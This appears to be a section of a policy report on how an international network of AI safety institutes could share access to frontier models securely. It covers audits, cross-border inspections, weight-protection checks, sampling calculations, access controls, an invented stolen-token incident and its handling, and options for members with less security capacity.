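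Some suppliers had told Reuters that compliance cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that long waits for auditors made them reconsider defence work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The CMMC scheme had around 100 assessors, but experts quoted by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought it needed thousands.

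The US Small Business Administration estimated that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If those figures are roughly right, a self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much, so most of the money goes toward meeting and documenting the requirements. Actual costs vary widely. The head of a five-person company told Congress that he had been quoted a total of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wanted the government to mark sensitive information more clearly so that fewer companies would need the certificate.

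The pause is weak evidence about whether outside audits improve security, because the department's stated reasons were cost and administrative burden. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, did call compliance "a point in time check", a criticism that applies to any audit. An institute can pass in March and no longer meet the standard in April, for example because it gave a departed employee's laptop to a new tester.

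For the Network, the American experience suggests two precautions. Before making a certificate a condition of access, an official should find out whether enough qualified assessors are available. If the wait is too long, members may end up assessing themselves instead. The check should also cover as little as possible. Auditing the invented institute's room, four laptops and results machine would take a small fraction of the work of auditing the whole organisation.

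### Inspections across borders

CMMC mostly involves a government checking companies that want its contracts. Checks between states are more delicate, and inspections of smallpox virus stocks are one of the longest-running examples. Only two laboratories may keep the virus, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at Vector, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends teams of biosafety experts to both about every two years. They examine how each laboratory stores the virus, maintains its containment systems and trains its staff. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details.

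Russia and the United States both accept these visits. It probably helps that the inspectors come on behalf of WHO instead of a rival government, and that they can judge a freezer and its locks without taking any virus away. WHO can recommend improvements but cannot force either government to make them.

The inspectors also see only the places the two governments have declared. In July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Even a thorough inspection in Atlanta would not have found them.

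Inspectors can visit without learning the inspected state's secrets if both sides agree beforehand on what the inspectors may observe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty did this for unarmed surveillance flights. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution, or provide its own aircraft for the flight.

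An AI institute could use the same idea. It would supply the cameras and test laptops, the visitors would check that the equipment worked, and both sides would agree on a list of rooms and questions. The visitors would leave their phones outside, and the institute would turn off any screen unrelated to the project.

The Network has no inspectors, but its members could lend a few staff to a joint inspection team. This would spare a small institute separate visits from several governments. Some members might object to a team that included officials from a country they compete with.

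### Checking the protection of weights without seeing them

If an institute holds a model's weights, the provider will want to know that they are secure, but giving an inspector access to the file would add another person who could steal it. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification may be especially suitable for international cooperation, even between rivals. Officials can't yet order a finished verification product, but some partial checks are possible with ordinary tools.

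One way to test a member's security is to replace the model weights with a dummy file of the same size and let an attack team try to steal it. The team can test the locks, logins and alarms without putting the real weights at risk.

Another is to check the limit on how fast data can leave the server. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the server can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, copying the whole file over the network would take

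2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, and accepted a somewhat worse model, would still need 500 days. To confirm this, the inspector has to examine the device that enforces the limit and its traffic records, but never the weights. The calculation doesn't cover someone who carries a disk out of the building, so the inspector also needs to count the disks and check the seals on the machines.

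Hardware can provide a third kind of evidence. Enclaves produce signed reports that can show the provider which software a server has loaded, and a digital fingerprint can confirm that the server is running the agreed model. The provider does not need to visit or see the institute's other work. However, the report covers only that server, and no method can prove that nobody has a second copy of the model elsewhere.

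### How many machines to check

An inspector who can't examine every machine can choose some at random. Suppose that 5% of a large group of machines lack a required control, such as disk encryption. Each randomly chosen machine has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all of *n* machines pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 59 machines, 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, which gives a chance of just over 95%. With 58 machines it is slightly under 95%.

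The number of machines to check depends much more on how common the fault is than on how many machines there are. If only 1% lack the control, the inspector needs to check 299 machines for the same chance of finding one. A small group needs slightly fewer checks, because the inspector never picks the same machine twice. In a group of 200 machines with 10 faulty ones, checking 51 is enough.

A clean sample strongly suggests that carelessness is not widespread, but it can easily miss a single unsafe machine. If one of 1,000 machines lacks the control, a sample of 59 has only a 5.9% chance of including it, and a thief may need only that one. Inspectors should therefore examine every machine that holds weights or dangerous results, and sample the rest. They should choose the sample themselves and name the machines only on arrival, so that nobody can fix them in advance.

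The method fails against a state that hides machines. Inspectors choose from a list, so a machine that isn't on the list can't be selected. Suppose an institute declares 1,000 machines, all protected, and keeps 50 unprotected ones in another building. Nearly 5% of its machines lack the control, but the inspectors could check all 1,000 on the list and find nothing wrong.

The remedy is to check the list against records that the institute doesn't control, such as chip suppliers' sales, electricity use or network traffic. These records would probably reveal a hidden cluster, but not a single disk in a drawer, which uses no electricity and can hold a complete copy of a model. If a provider seriously suspects that a government would cheat, more inspections won't solve the problem, and the provider shouldn't send the weights.

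For the queries in the invented case, an assessor can check all five of the institute's project machines (four laptops and one results machine) in a day, so the official doesn't need a sample.

### Leaks through outside partners

Even a thorough check before a project starts can't prevent everything that may go wrong during it. The best-known leak through outside partners is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which Hurel and colleagues attribute to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection. Approving the researchers beforehand was not enough, because they received a file that anyone could copy.

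More recent cases involve less valuable material. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that a contractor had left a folder open containing guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of how access can persist, though there was no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

A month later, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen digital tokens from Drift, an outside chatbot service that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Such a token keeps a user or program logged in, so whoever holds it may not need the password. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data without breaking into Salesforce itself. Salesforce's customers had legitimate reasons for trusting the chatbot.

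An April 2026 report that outsiders had accessed Anthropic's Mythos through a vendor would be a closer parallel to the invented case. Anthropic was still investigating at the time, so it is better to treat that case as unconfirmed.

### Controls while access is open

Hurel and colleagues list controls for outside testing under the headings technical, procedural and contractual. The following selection arranges them by when they apply:

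| Stage | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Physical security keys, multifactor login, the fewest permissions that allow the work | Personnel screening, security training | A security assessment of the tester |
| During access | An environment from which users can't export data | Session logs and review, monitoring for unusual activity | Notice of any breach, and notice of dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
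| At the end | Credentials that expire automatically | A checklist for closing accounts, checks on who still has access | An end date, destruction of data, a search for dormant accounts |

The list makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and makes the developer and the tester share responsibility for the contractual controls and most of the procedural ones. When two sides share a task, each can easily expect the other to do it, so the agreement should name one person for each task.

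Expiring credentials are the simplest control, because access ends even if everyone forgets about the project. In the invented case, the developer can set each login to expire at the end of the day's session, so a stolen one is useless by the evening.

Both sides should review the sessions. The developer has the prompts and can see whether they concern the simulated hospital. The institute can notice things the developer can't, such as a login from the account of a tester who was on holiday that day. The developer should therefore send the institute a list of logins every evening.

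Hurel and colleagues ask for data to be destroyed but don't explain how a tester could prove that it was. A signed statement is only another self-declaration. Encryption can provide stronger evidence. The institute stores its dangerous results in encrypted form, and the developer holds the key, which the results machine has to request each time a tester opens a file. On the agreed date the developer destroys the key, and the files become unreadable even if copies remain on a backup. This doesn't deal with photographs of the screen or printed pages. The institute could also let an assessor watch it destroy the disk, but that would prove only that that particular disk was destroyed.

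The list also has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access. If the official later approves fine-tuning, the developer should take a digital fingerprint of its main model before and after the project. If the fingerprints match, the testers changed only their separate copy.

### Suspension, appeal and restoration

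A developer that finds a stranger using a tester's account can't wait for two governments to meet, but the institute shouldn't permanently lose a project because of one alarm that may be false. An agreement can protect both if it lets the developer close access immediately and then requires reasons, a deadline and a way to restore access.

CMMC has some useful rules for checking compliance and handling appeals. Its programme office can investigate a supplier's status after a report from a private assessor or anyone else who knows the supplier's security, according to the federal rule reprinted on CustomsMobile. If government assessors then find that the supplier doesn't comply, their result overrides the earlier one. The supplier has 21 days to appeal against a government assessment in writing and must identify the disputed requirements, according to the eCFR.

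An agreement on model access could use these steps:

1. The developer closes the affected accounts at once, without needing anyone's permission, and calls the institute.
2. The institute preserves the evidence. It disconnects the affected machines but doesn't wipe them, and it sends a written account within three days.
3. Within five working days, the developer and the two governments state in writing which access remains closed, why, and what the institute must do to regain it. If they miss the deadline, the accounts that had no part in the incident reopen.
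4. An assessor whom both sides accept checks the repairs.
5. The institute may appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The disputed access stays closed until the appeal ends.
6. The developer restores access in stages, or ends it permanently and gives the reason.

The American period of 21 days for an appeal is too long for a test that lasts 20 working days. Five working days to appeal and ten for an answer would be more suitable, and the test should be extended by any days lost to the suspension. Otherwise the institute could win its appeal after the test had ended.

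The agreement should also list the grounds for permanent termination. Good grounds would be hiding an incident, refusing a check, passing material to someone who isn't approved to receive it, or failing to fix a serious weakness by the deadline. A single theft that the institute reports promptly should not be one of these grounds. If every reported theft ended a project, a tester who lost a key would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it, and the developer would lose the early warning it needs.

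These steps deal only with the institute's own security, so they wouldn't help against a general order such as the one in June 2026.

### A stolen account in the invented case

On the eighth day of testing, a tester breaks the rules by opening a personal email on the project laptop, and a malicious attachment installs itself. That afternoon the tester and a second tester log in together, each with a physical key, as the agreement requires. The attachment copies the token that keeps the first tester's session open, and an attacker uses it to join the session from another country. The keys can't prevent this because both testers have already logged in.

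Eleven minutes later, the developer's monitoring flags questions about a real electricity company. Nobody knows yet how many laptops are affected, so an employee closes all four accounts and calls the institute. The testers confirm that they didn't ask the questions. They disconnect the laptops but leave them switched on so that an investigator can examine the memory.

The developer reads the full log for those eleven minutes. The attacker sent 34 prompts, and six of the answers contain useful detail about breaking into the company's systems. Suspending access cannot retrieve those answers. The developer tells both governments the same evening, and they warn the electricity company.

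The institute also tells the owner of the cluster, where its staff are using their GPU-hours on a published model. The owner cancels the staff's logins, issues new ones and searches its records for the attacker's network address. It finds no match, and the work resumes the next day. A longer suspension would have punished the institute without protecting anyone, because the cluster holds no secret model and the laptops never connected to it.

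The written account arrives on the third day and includes an admission that the tester broke the rule about personal email. On the fifth working day, the developer and the governments set their conditions. The institute must replace the four laptops, block email and ordinary web browsing on the new ones, and remove that tester from the project. The developer must tie each session to the institute's network address, so that a stolen token won't work from anywhere else. The conditions cover both organizations because the attack depended on a gap at each.

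The institute appeals the tester's removal but accepts everything else. The tester reported the email as soon as the developer called and is the institute's only specialist in hospital systems. The appeal goes to a reviewer from a government security agency that took no part in the decision. The reviewer allows the tester to prepare the tests and read the scores, but not to log in. Meanwhile, the institute's government checks the background of a replacement.

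An assessor then examines all five machines and tries to join a test session from outside the institute with a copied token, but the attempt fails. For the first day afterwards, the testers use only a version of the model with its normal safeguards. The developer finds nothing unusual in the logs and reopens access to the reduced-safeguard model for the remaining 12 testing days.

The result would be different if the tester had noticed a strange login two days earlier and the institute had decided to say nothing until the tests were over. The technical repairs would be the same, but the developer could no longer rely on the institute to report the next incident and would have good reason to end the project. If it did, the institute would lose its accounts, the developer would destroy the key to the stored results, and the testers would still have to keep what they had learned secret.

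## Provide access for members with less security capacity

The institute in the invented case recovered from the stolen account because it could afford four new laptops and its government could check a replacement tester. Some members would struggle to do even that. A small member may need years to meet a requirement that the British institute can meet from its existing budget. The official therefore needs to know how much members' security capacity differs, how much danger a member with weak security adds, and what access that member can have while it improves.

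### How unequal the members are

Britain's AI Security Institute is by far the best funded of the institutes with published figures. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a separate British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access.

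The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much. A loan from a government technology fund probably explains the difference. IFP, an American think tank, includes the loan and arrives at about $15 million. The administration wants to raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), but Congress had not approved this as of June.

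Japan's government has compared its institute with these two and found it badly under-resourced. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, lists 31 staff, including people who also work elsewhere, and a supplementary budget of ¥380 million for fiscal 2024. That is £1.9 million at the plan's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound. According to the plan, the institute has not built its own tests or looked for backdoors in models because it lacks people and money. The government has since added ¥8.8 billion, or about £44 million, in a single supplementary budget.

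Singapore and Kenya are harder to classify. Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, but that money also pays for research on privacy and other subjects. Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute, so an official could learn little from a national AI budget about the office that would receive access. In the table, "ask" marks figures that an official should request from the member.

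| Member | Institute's money | Staff | Clearance system | Domestic compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million | More than 200 in September 2025 | Long established | Priority access to public machines |
| United States | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | About 30 in 2024 | Long established | Public research machines and the largest private supply |
| Japan | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplement, ¥8.8 billion in the next | 31 in April 2026, with 60 and then 100 planned | Extended by a law in force since May 2025 | Dedicated test machines in preparation |
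| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022, not only for AI testing | Ask | Ask | A national supercomputing centre; ask what the institute may use |
| Kenya | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The table has no column for secure premises because institutes have good reason not to publish descriptions of them. The official should ask all five members for this information in confidence.

An institute's budget is a poor guide to its security. The American institute has a small budget, but it belongs to a government with a very large clearance system and many guarded buildings. A richer institute in a country without either might find it harder to protect a secret. Comparing budgets is more useful for estimating how much help a member will need.

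### Whether a national index could replace the check

An official short of time might prefer a ready-made score. The best known is the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It scores countries on their laws, technical measures, organisations, training and cooperation. For example, a country earns points for having a national strategy or a team that responds to cyberattacks.

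The index would not distinguish between the five members in the table, because its 2024 edition put all of them in the top tier, along with 41 other countries. That may be a fair judgement of their national commitments, but it doesn't reflect the large differences between their institutes. For example, a national response team counts towards a country's score even if the team has never visited that country's institute.

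The index can also understate an institute's security. An institute in a low-scoring country could have a well-guarded room, five well-managed machines and testers whom a trusted partner has checked. If the provider required a minimum national score, it would exclude that institute because of weaknesses elsewhere in the country.

The official can more reasonably use the index as a source of questions. If a country has no response team, the official should ask who would help the institute investigate if a login were stolen at night. If the country has no law against breaking into computers, the agreement may need to rely more on technical controls. The answers can change the conditions of access, but the official still has to check the institute itself.

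### How much risk the weakest member adds

The case for strict admission is easiest to see when every member holds a copy of the same secret. Assume that ten members each hold a model's weights, that each has a 2% chance of a compromise in a year, and that the compromises are independent, so that one does not change the chance of another. All ten stay safe with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is therefore

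1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one of the ten is much weaker, with a 20% chance, the result is

1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 33%.

If nine members each have a 2% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one is breached is about 17%. Admitting a tenth member with a 20% chance roughly doubles the risk for everyone, to 33%. Help therefore reduces the risk most when it goes to the weakest member. Halving that member's chance to 10% would bring the total down to 25%, while halving the chance at all nine stronger members would only bring it down to 27%.

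The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The assumption that breaches are independent is also doubtful, because members use much of the same software and a single flaw can expose them all at once. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Members may also share a supplier. An attacker who has broken into one institute may find other members' email addresses and passwords there.

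The calculation doesn't have to assume that breaches are independent if the official accepts a range. The total chance of a breach in a given year is lowest, at 20%, if the stronger members are breached only in years when the weakest one is. It is highest, at 38%, if no two members are ever breached in the same year, because the individual chances then add up. The weakest member matters a great deal in either case. An attacker who learns which member is weakest will probably concentrate on it, so the 20% estimate for that member could be too low.

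With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines, so members hold no copies of the weights. Ten members with logins might still face a 33% chance that someone steals at least one account, but the developer can close that account. The developer also has to make sure that a stolen account can't give access to the weights.

Hosting also concentrates risk, because if all ten members use one facility, a single failure can stop every test or expose every member's questions. Using two separate facilities would limit this risk but would again require a second copy of a model's weights.

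### Membership tiers

The most developed proposal for unequal members is from Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It has three tiers:

- Core members have an established institute and strong cybersecurity. They vote, lead working groups and can use everything the Network shares.
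- Associate members are countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning, or whose weaker cybersecurity or political position makes core members reluctant to work closely with them. They join working groups and get some shared resources, but do not vote.
- Observers include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies. They contribute expertise to particular projects.

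Many international bodies already have tiered membership. Adan and colleagues mention the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the International Organization for Standardization. Tiers cost little money, but members have to agree on the criteria, and a country that expected full membership may be insulted by a lower tier.

The proposal ties voting rights to access to sensitive material, but an official could separate them. Under the proposal, a country with weak computer security would lose its vote on how to test models, although voting on a test method requires no secret information. All ten members could instead keep equal votes on research and methods, while the party whose material is at risk decides who receives it. That control would also address a core member's possible objection that it would suffer most from a leak.

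Access tiers also work better when they are assigned to projects rather than countries. The hypothetical institute is ready for research on a published model and for supervised queries, but it is far from ready to hold weights. A single tier for the whole country would be too generous for some projects or too strict for others.

Promotion to the top tier would not give a member access to unreleased models either. Adan and colleagues advise against sharing such access across the Network for now, partly because some members have weaker cybersecurity and partly because developers prefer to deal with institutes one at a time. Tiers can determine which members receive sensitive test methods, for example, but each developer would still decide who can access its model.

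### Facilities, secondments, upgrades and time limits

Other remedies improve a less secure member's protection instead of giving it a lower status. Most of their cost is staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee of the American institute costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Staff will cost less in many other countries, so the sums below are closer to an upper estimate for most members.

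A shared facility would spare small institutes the expense of monitoring systems around the clock on their own. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. At the American rate of $350,000 per employee, that is $1.75 million a year. Ten members that each hired such a team would spend $17.5 million a year, while one team at a hosted facility could serve them all. The facility could belong to a developer, a larger institute or a region.

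*Safer together*, an article on work by the think tank The Future Society, points to the European Union's seat in the Network as a model for regional institutes that represent several countries. An African or South-East Asian institute could likewise represent several countries with one guarded room and one security team. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, describes a Network programme to set up regional hubs, but the account is second-hand, so a member should confirm with the Network's coordinator that the programme exists before planning around it.

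Every shared facility makes its users dependent on the host. *Safer together* warns that relying too heavily on partner institutes could be damaging if political changes ended the cooperation. The agreement should therefore let a visiting member take its permitted results and its test software with it at short notice.

A sponsored secondment sends staff to a stronger institute, and that institute or another government pays. Two people for six months would cost about $350,000. They would learn how to run a sensitive test and how a secure office works. A 20-person institute would lose a tenth of its staff during that time, and the host might offer the best ones a job. Secondees who work on an American model may still need permission under American export rules, but they can train on a published model instead.

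Japan is already trying secondments within its own government. Its Cabinet Office planned to place 13 officials from other ministries in the institute for one or two years, including three to work on AI security and national security. The secondments bring in people who already know how to handle sensitive information, but these officials return to their home ministries just as they have learned the work.

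In a funded upgrade, a richer member pays for another member's locks, machines or training. The closest precedent is US funding, from the 1990s, for better fences, locks and record-keeping at Russian nuclear sites. The United States paid because stolen material would have endangered Americans too. Russia ended most of this cooperation in 2014 as relations worsened. The equipment stayed, but the two governments could no longer maintain and check it together. A donor to an AI institute should pay for several years of upkeep and train local staff to take over.

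Time-limited admission lets a member start before it has met every requirement and sets a deadline for meeting the rest. Under the American CMMC scheme, for example, defence suppliers can hold a conditional certificate for up to 180 days while they close a limited set of gaps. This arrangement requires the provider to pay for another check. If the reviewer is late, the member could lose access through no fault of its own, so the agreement should extend access until the reviewer has decided.

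| Remedy | Approximate cost | Dependence it creates | Who has tried something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership tiers | Mostly staff time | On the judgement of the top tier | International bodies for finance and standards |
| Hosted or regional facility | $1.75 million a year for a security team, plus the building and machines | On the host's continued consent | The European Union, for shared representation |
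| Sponsored secondment | $350,000 for two people for six months | On the host for training | Japan, between its own ministries |
| Funded upgrade | From a few laptops to a new secure room | On the donor for maintenance | The United States, at Russian nuclear sites |
| Time-limited admission | One additional check for each renewal | On the reviewer's punctuality | The United States, for defence suppliers |

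For most small members, a hosted facility with a time limit should come first. It protects the model immediately, while tiers alone don't improve anyone's security and upgrades take time. Secondments are a useful second step, because a member that only visits other members' facilities may never learn to run its own.

### Japan's security clearance law

Japan has gone further and changed its laws. Since 2014 it had cleared people to handle secrets about defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism, but the system covered little of the economic and technical information that its allies also protect. In May 2024 parliament passed a law that extended clearances to sensitive government information about critical infrastructure and supply chains. One argument for the law was that Japanese companies were missing out on joint projects with allies because their staff had no clearance that foreign partners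 would accept.

The law took effect in May 2025. It lets the government check officials and company employees who need the information, with their consent. The checks cover criminal records, drug use, drinking, mental health, debts and family members' nationality. Someone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years. Critics worried about privacy and about pressure on employees to consent.

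The AI institute is now part of the same effort. Japan's Cabinet Office plans to use the clearance system to manage the institute's information, according to its April plan. The governing party wants foreign developers to commission the institute to test their models before release. In December 2025, the prime minister ordered ministers to aim for a staff of 200, about the size of the British institute. Under the April plan, the institute would have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the target four years after its foundation.

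The law helps with only part of the problem because it protects information that the Japanese government has designated. An American company's unreleased model doesn't become designated information just because a Japanese official queries it, and an American developer is not obliged to accept a Japanese clearance. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, before most of its planned expansion.

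Once Japan has a national system for checking people to a standard that its allies understand, each new project needs less negotiation, and other agencies can use the same system. But for a small country that wants to give four people access to one model, passing a new law would probably be too slow. It can start with background checks for those four and decide later whether it expects enough joint work to justify the law.

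### What exclusion and lenient admission cost

Excluding members with less security capacity makes some dangers harder to find. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Kiswahili, which the Network included in its multilingual tests in 2025. Local staff are also more likely to notice that a model gives instructions for attacking a payment system used mainly in their country. If they can test the model only after its release, the public may encounter the problem first.

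Much of this work doesn't require a dangerous model, however. Kenyan testers could use the developer's interface to check refusals in Kiswahili before the release, on a version with its normal safeguards. They would therefore lose fairly little without access to model weights, but both they and the developer would lose a good deal if they were excluded from all early testing.

Legitimacy is harder to measure, but Adan and colleagues expect wider membership to give the Network more credibility and expose blind spots. Kore and Dhawan report critics' warning that institutes in poorer countries could become token members if they lack adequate money and technical capacity. A government that takes part only in harmless exercises has less reason to trust or act on a stronger member's finding that a model is safe. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026)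 promises more cooperation with South-East Asia and the Global South, so at least one better-resourced member sees a benefit in helping others.

Lenient admission carries a different kind of risk, because other people bear most of the harm. If a weak institute leaks a model, the developer loses its property, and the resulting attacks may hit countries that had no say in the decision to admit it. The developer might then withdraw from every institute, including the careful ones. An institute's good intentions and fair claim to membership don't reduce this risk.

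Security and inclusion conflict most over copies of weights and dangerous results. A member with weaker security should not receive these just to make the Network look inclusive. It has a much stronger claim to query models on someone else's machines, vote on methods, and receive money to improve its security. Members with stronger security could hardly justify refusing all of these on security grounds.

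### Whether security is a pretext

Members without access may suspect that security is a pretext for commercial advantage or political control, and events in 2026 gave them some grounds. Transformer reports that the American institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but that the results had little influence. It attributes the order to a struggle among people close to the president. If this is right, a technical assessment probably wasn't the main reason for the order. The officials could still have been sincerely worried, even if they didn't rely on the test results.

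Motives are difficult to prove, so the official should look at how the provider behaves. A real requirement usually exists in writing before a particular member asks for access. It names an attack it is meant to stop, and it applies to domestic testers in the same position. A rule that appears a week after an unwelcome request, or that American contractors with worse security don't have to follow, looks much more like a pretext.

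A developer that is worried about theft of its weights should welcome an institute's offer to send two testers to the developer's own building. If it refuses that too, without naming another risk, theft was probably not the reason. The developer may still have a legitimate reason, such as concern that testers will learn to bypass the model's filters, but it should state that reason so that the institute can respond.

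The best evidence of whether a security requirement is genuine comes after the institute has fixed what the provider asked for. If an independent assessor confirms the fix and the provider grants access, the requirement was probably genuine. If the provider raises a new objection after each fix, or drops the requirement in return for an unrelated trade concession, the case that it was a pretext is much stronger.

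This test can be unfair to a provider with secret information. Its government may know that a foreign intelligence service has a source inside the institute but be unable to say so without endangering its own source. The two governments could let a cleared reviewer from a third country see the evidence and report only whether it supports the refusal. The institute would have to accept an answer without an explanation, but someone outside the provider's government would have checked the evidence.

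A requirement made in good faith can also be unfair. If a provider insists on a clearance that a member's country doesn't issue, the member's testers can't comply, however trustworthy they are. The provider should say what the clearance is meant to establish and accept other evidence of that, such as a background check by a country that both sides trust.

### A dated path for the invented institute

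Suppose the hospital test ended in December 2026. The model did well on each step of the simulated attack but failed to combine them, the result that would justify a request for fine-tuning. The institute's government and the developer could agree on the following path, with invented dates:

1. In January 2027, the institute starts a 12-month provisional period. It keeps its vote in the Network, its research on the cluster and its supervised queries. Its government begins background checks on two more testers, so that a single departure doesn't stop the work.
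2. By the end of March, the institute hires its first full-time security employee and checks that its certificate covers the login system. In April, two testers begin six months at a larger institute, where they practise fine-tuning on a published model.
3. In June, a team from the institute's own government tries to break into the testing room, the laptops and the accounts. The institute has 60 days to repair any serious weakness, and an assessor whom the developer accepts confirms the repairs.
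4. In October, the two testers return. If the institute has passed the June check, the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on its own machines at the testers' request. They have 20 working days to test the new version through the existing workstation.
5. In January 2028, the developer and the governments review the year. If it went well, the institute gets access on these terms for two years, with the reviews that the agreement already requires. Two testers may also spend a week on the developer's premises to examine the model's internals if they have a question that needs it.

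At the American rate, the secondment and the security employee would cost about $700,000 in the first year, or about $78,000 for each of the other nine members if they split it equally. That share would be less than 1% of even the American institute's current budget. Adan and colleagues suggest that contributions could eventually depend on the size of each member's economy.

The developer should also have a deadline of ten working days to respond after receiving evidence for a step, and should give a reason if the answer is no. If the institute misses a deadline, it keeps the access it has already earned and gets one six-month extension. The existing grounds for suspending or ending access still apply.

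There is no date for a transfer of weights, because the institute still has no question that requires one.
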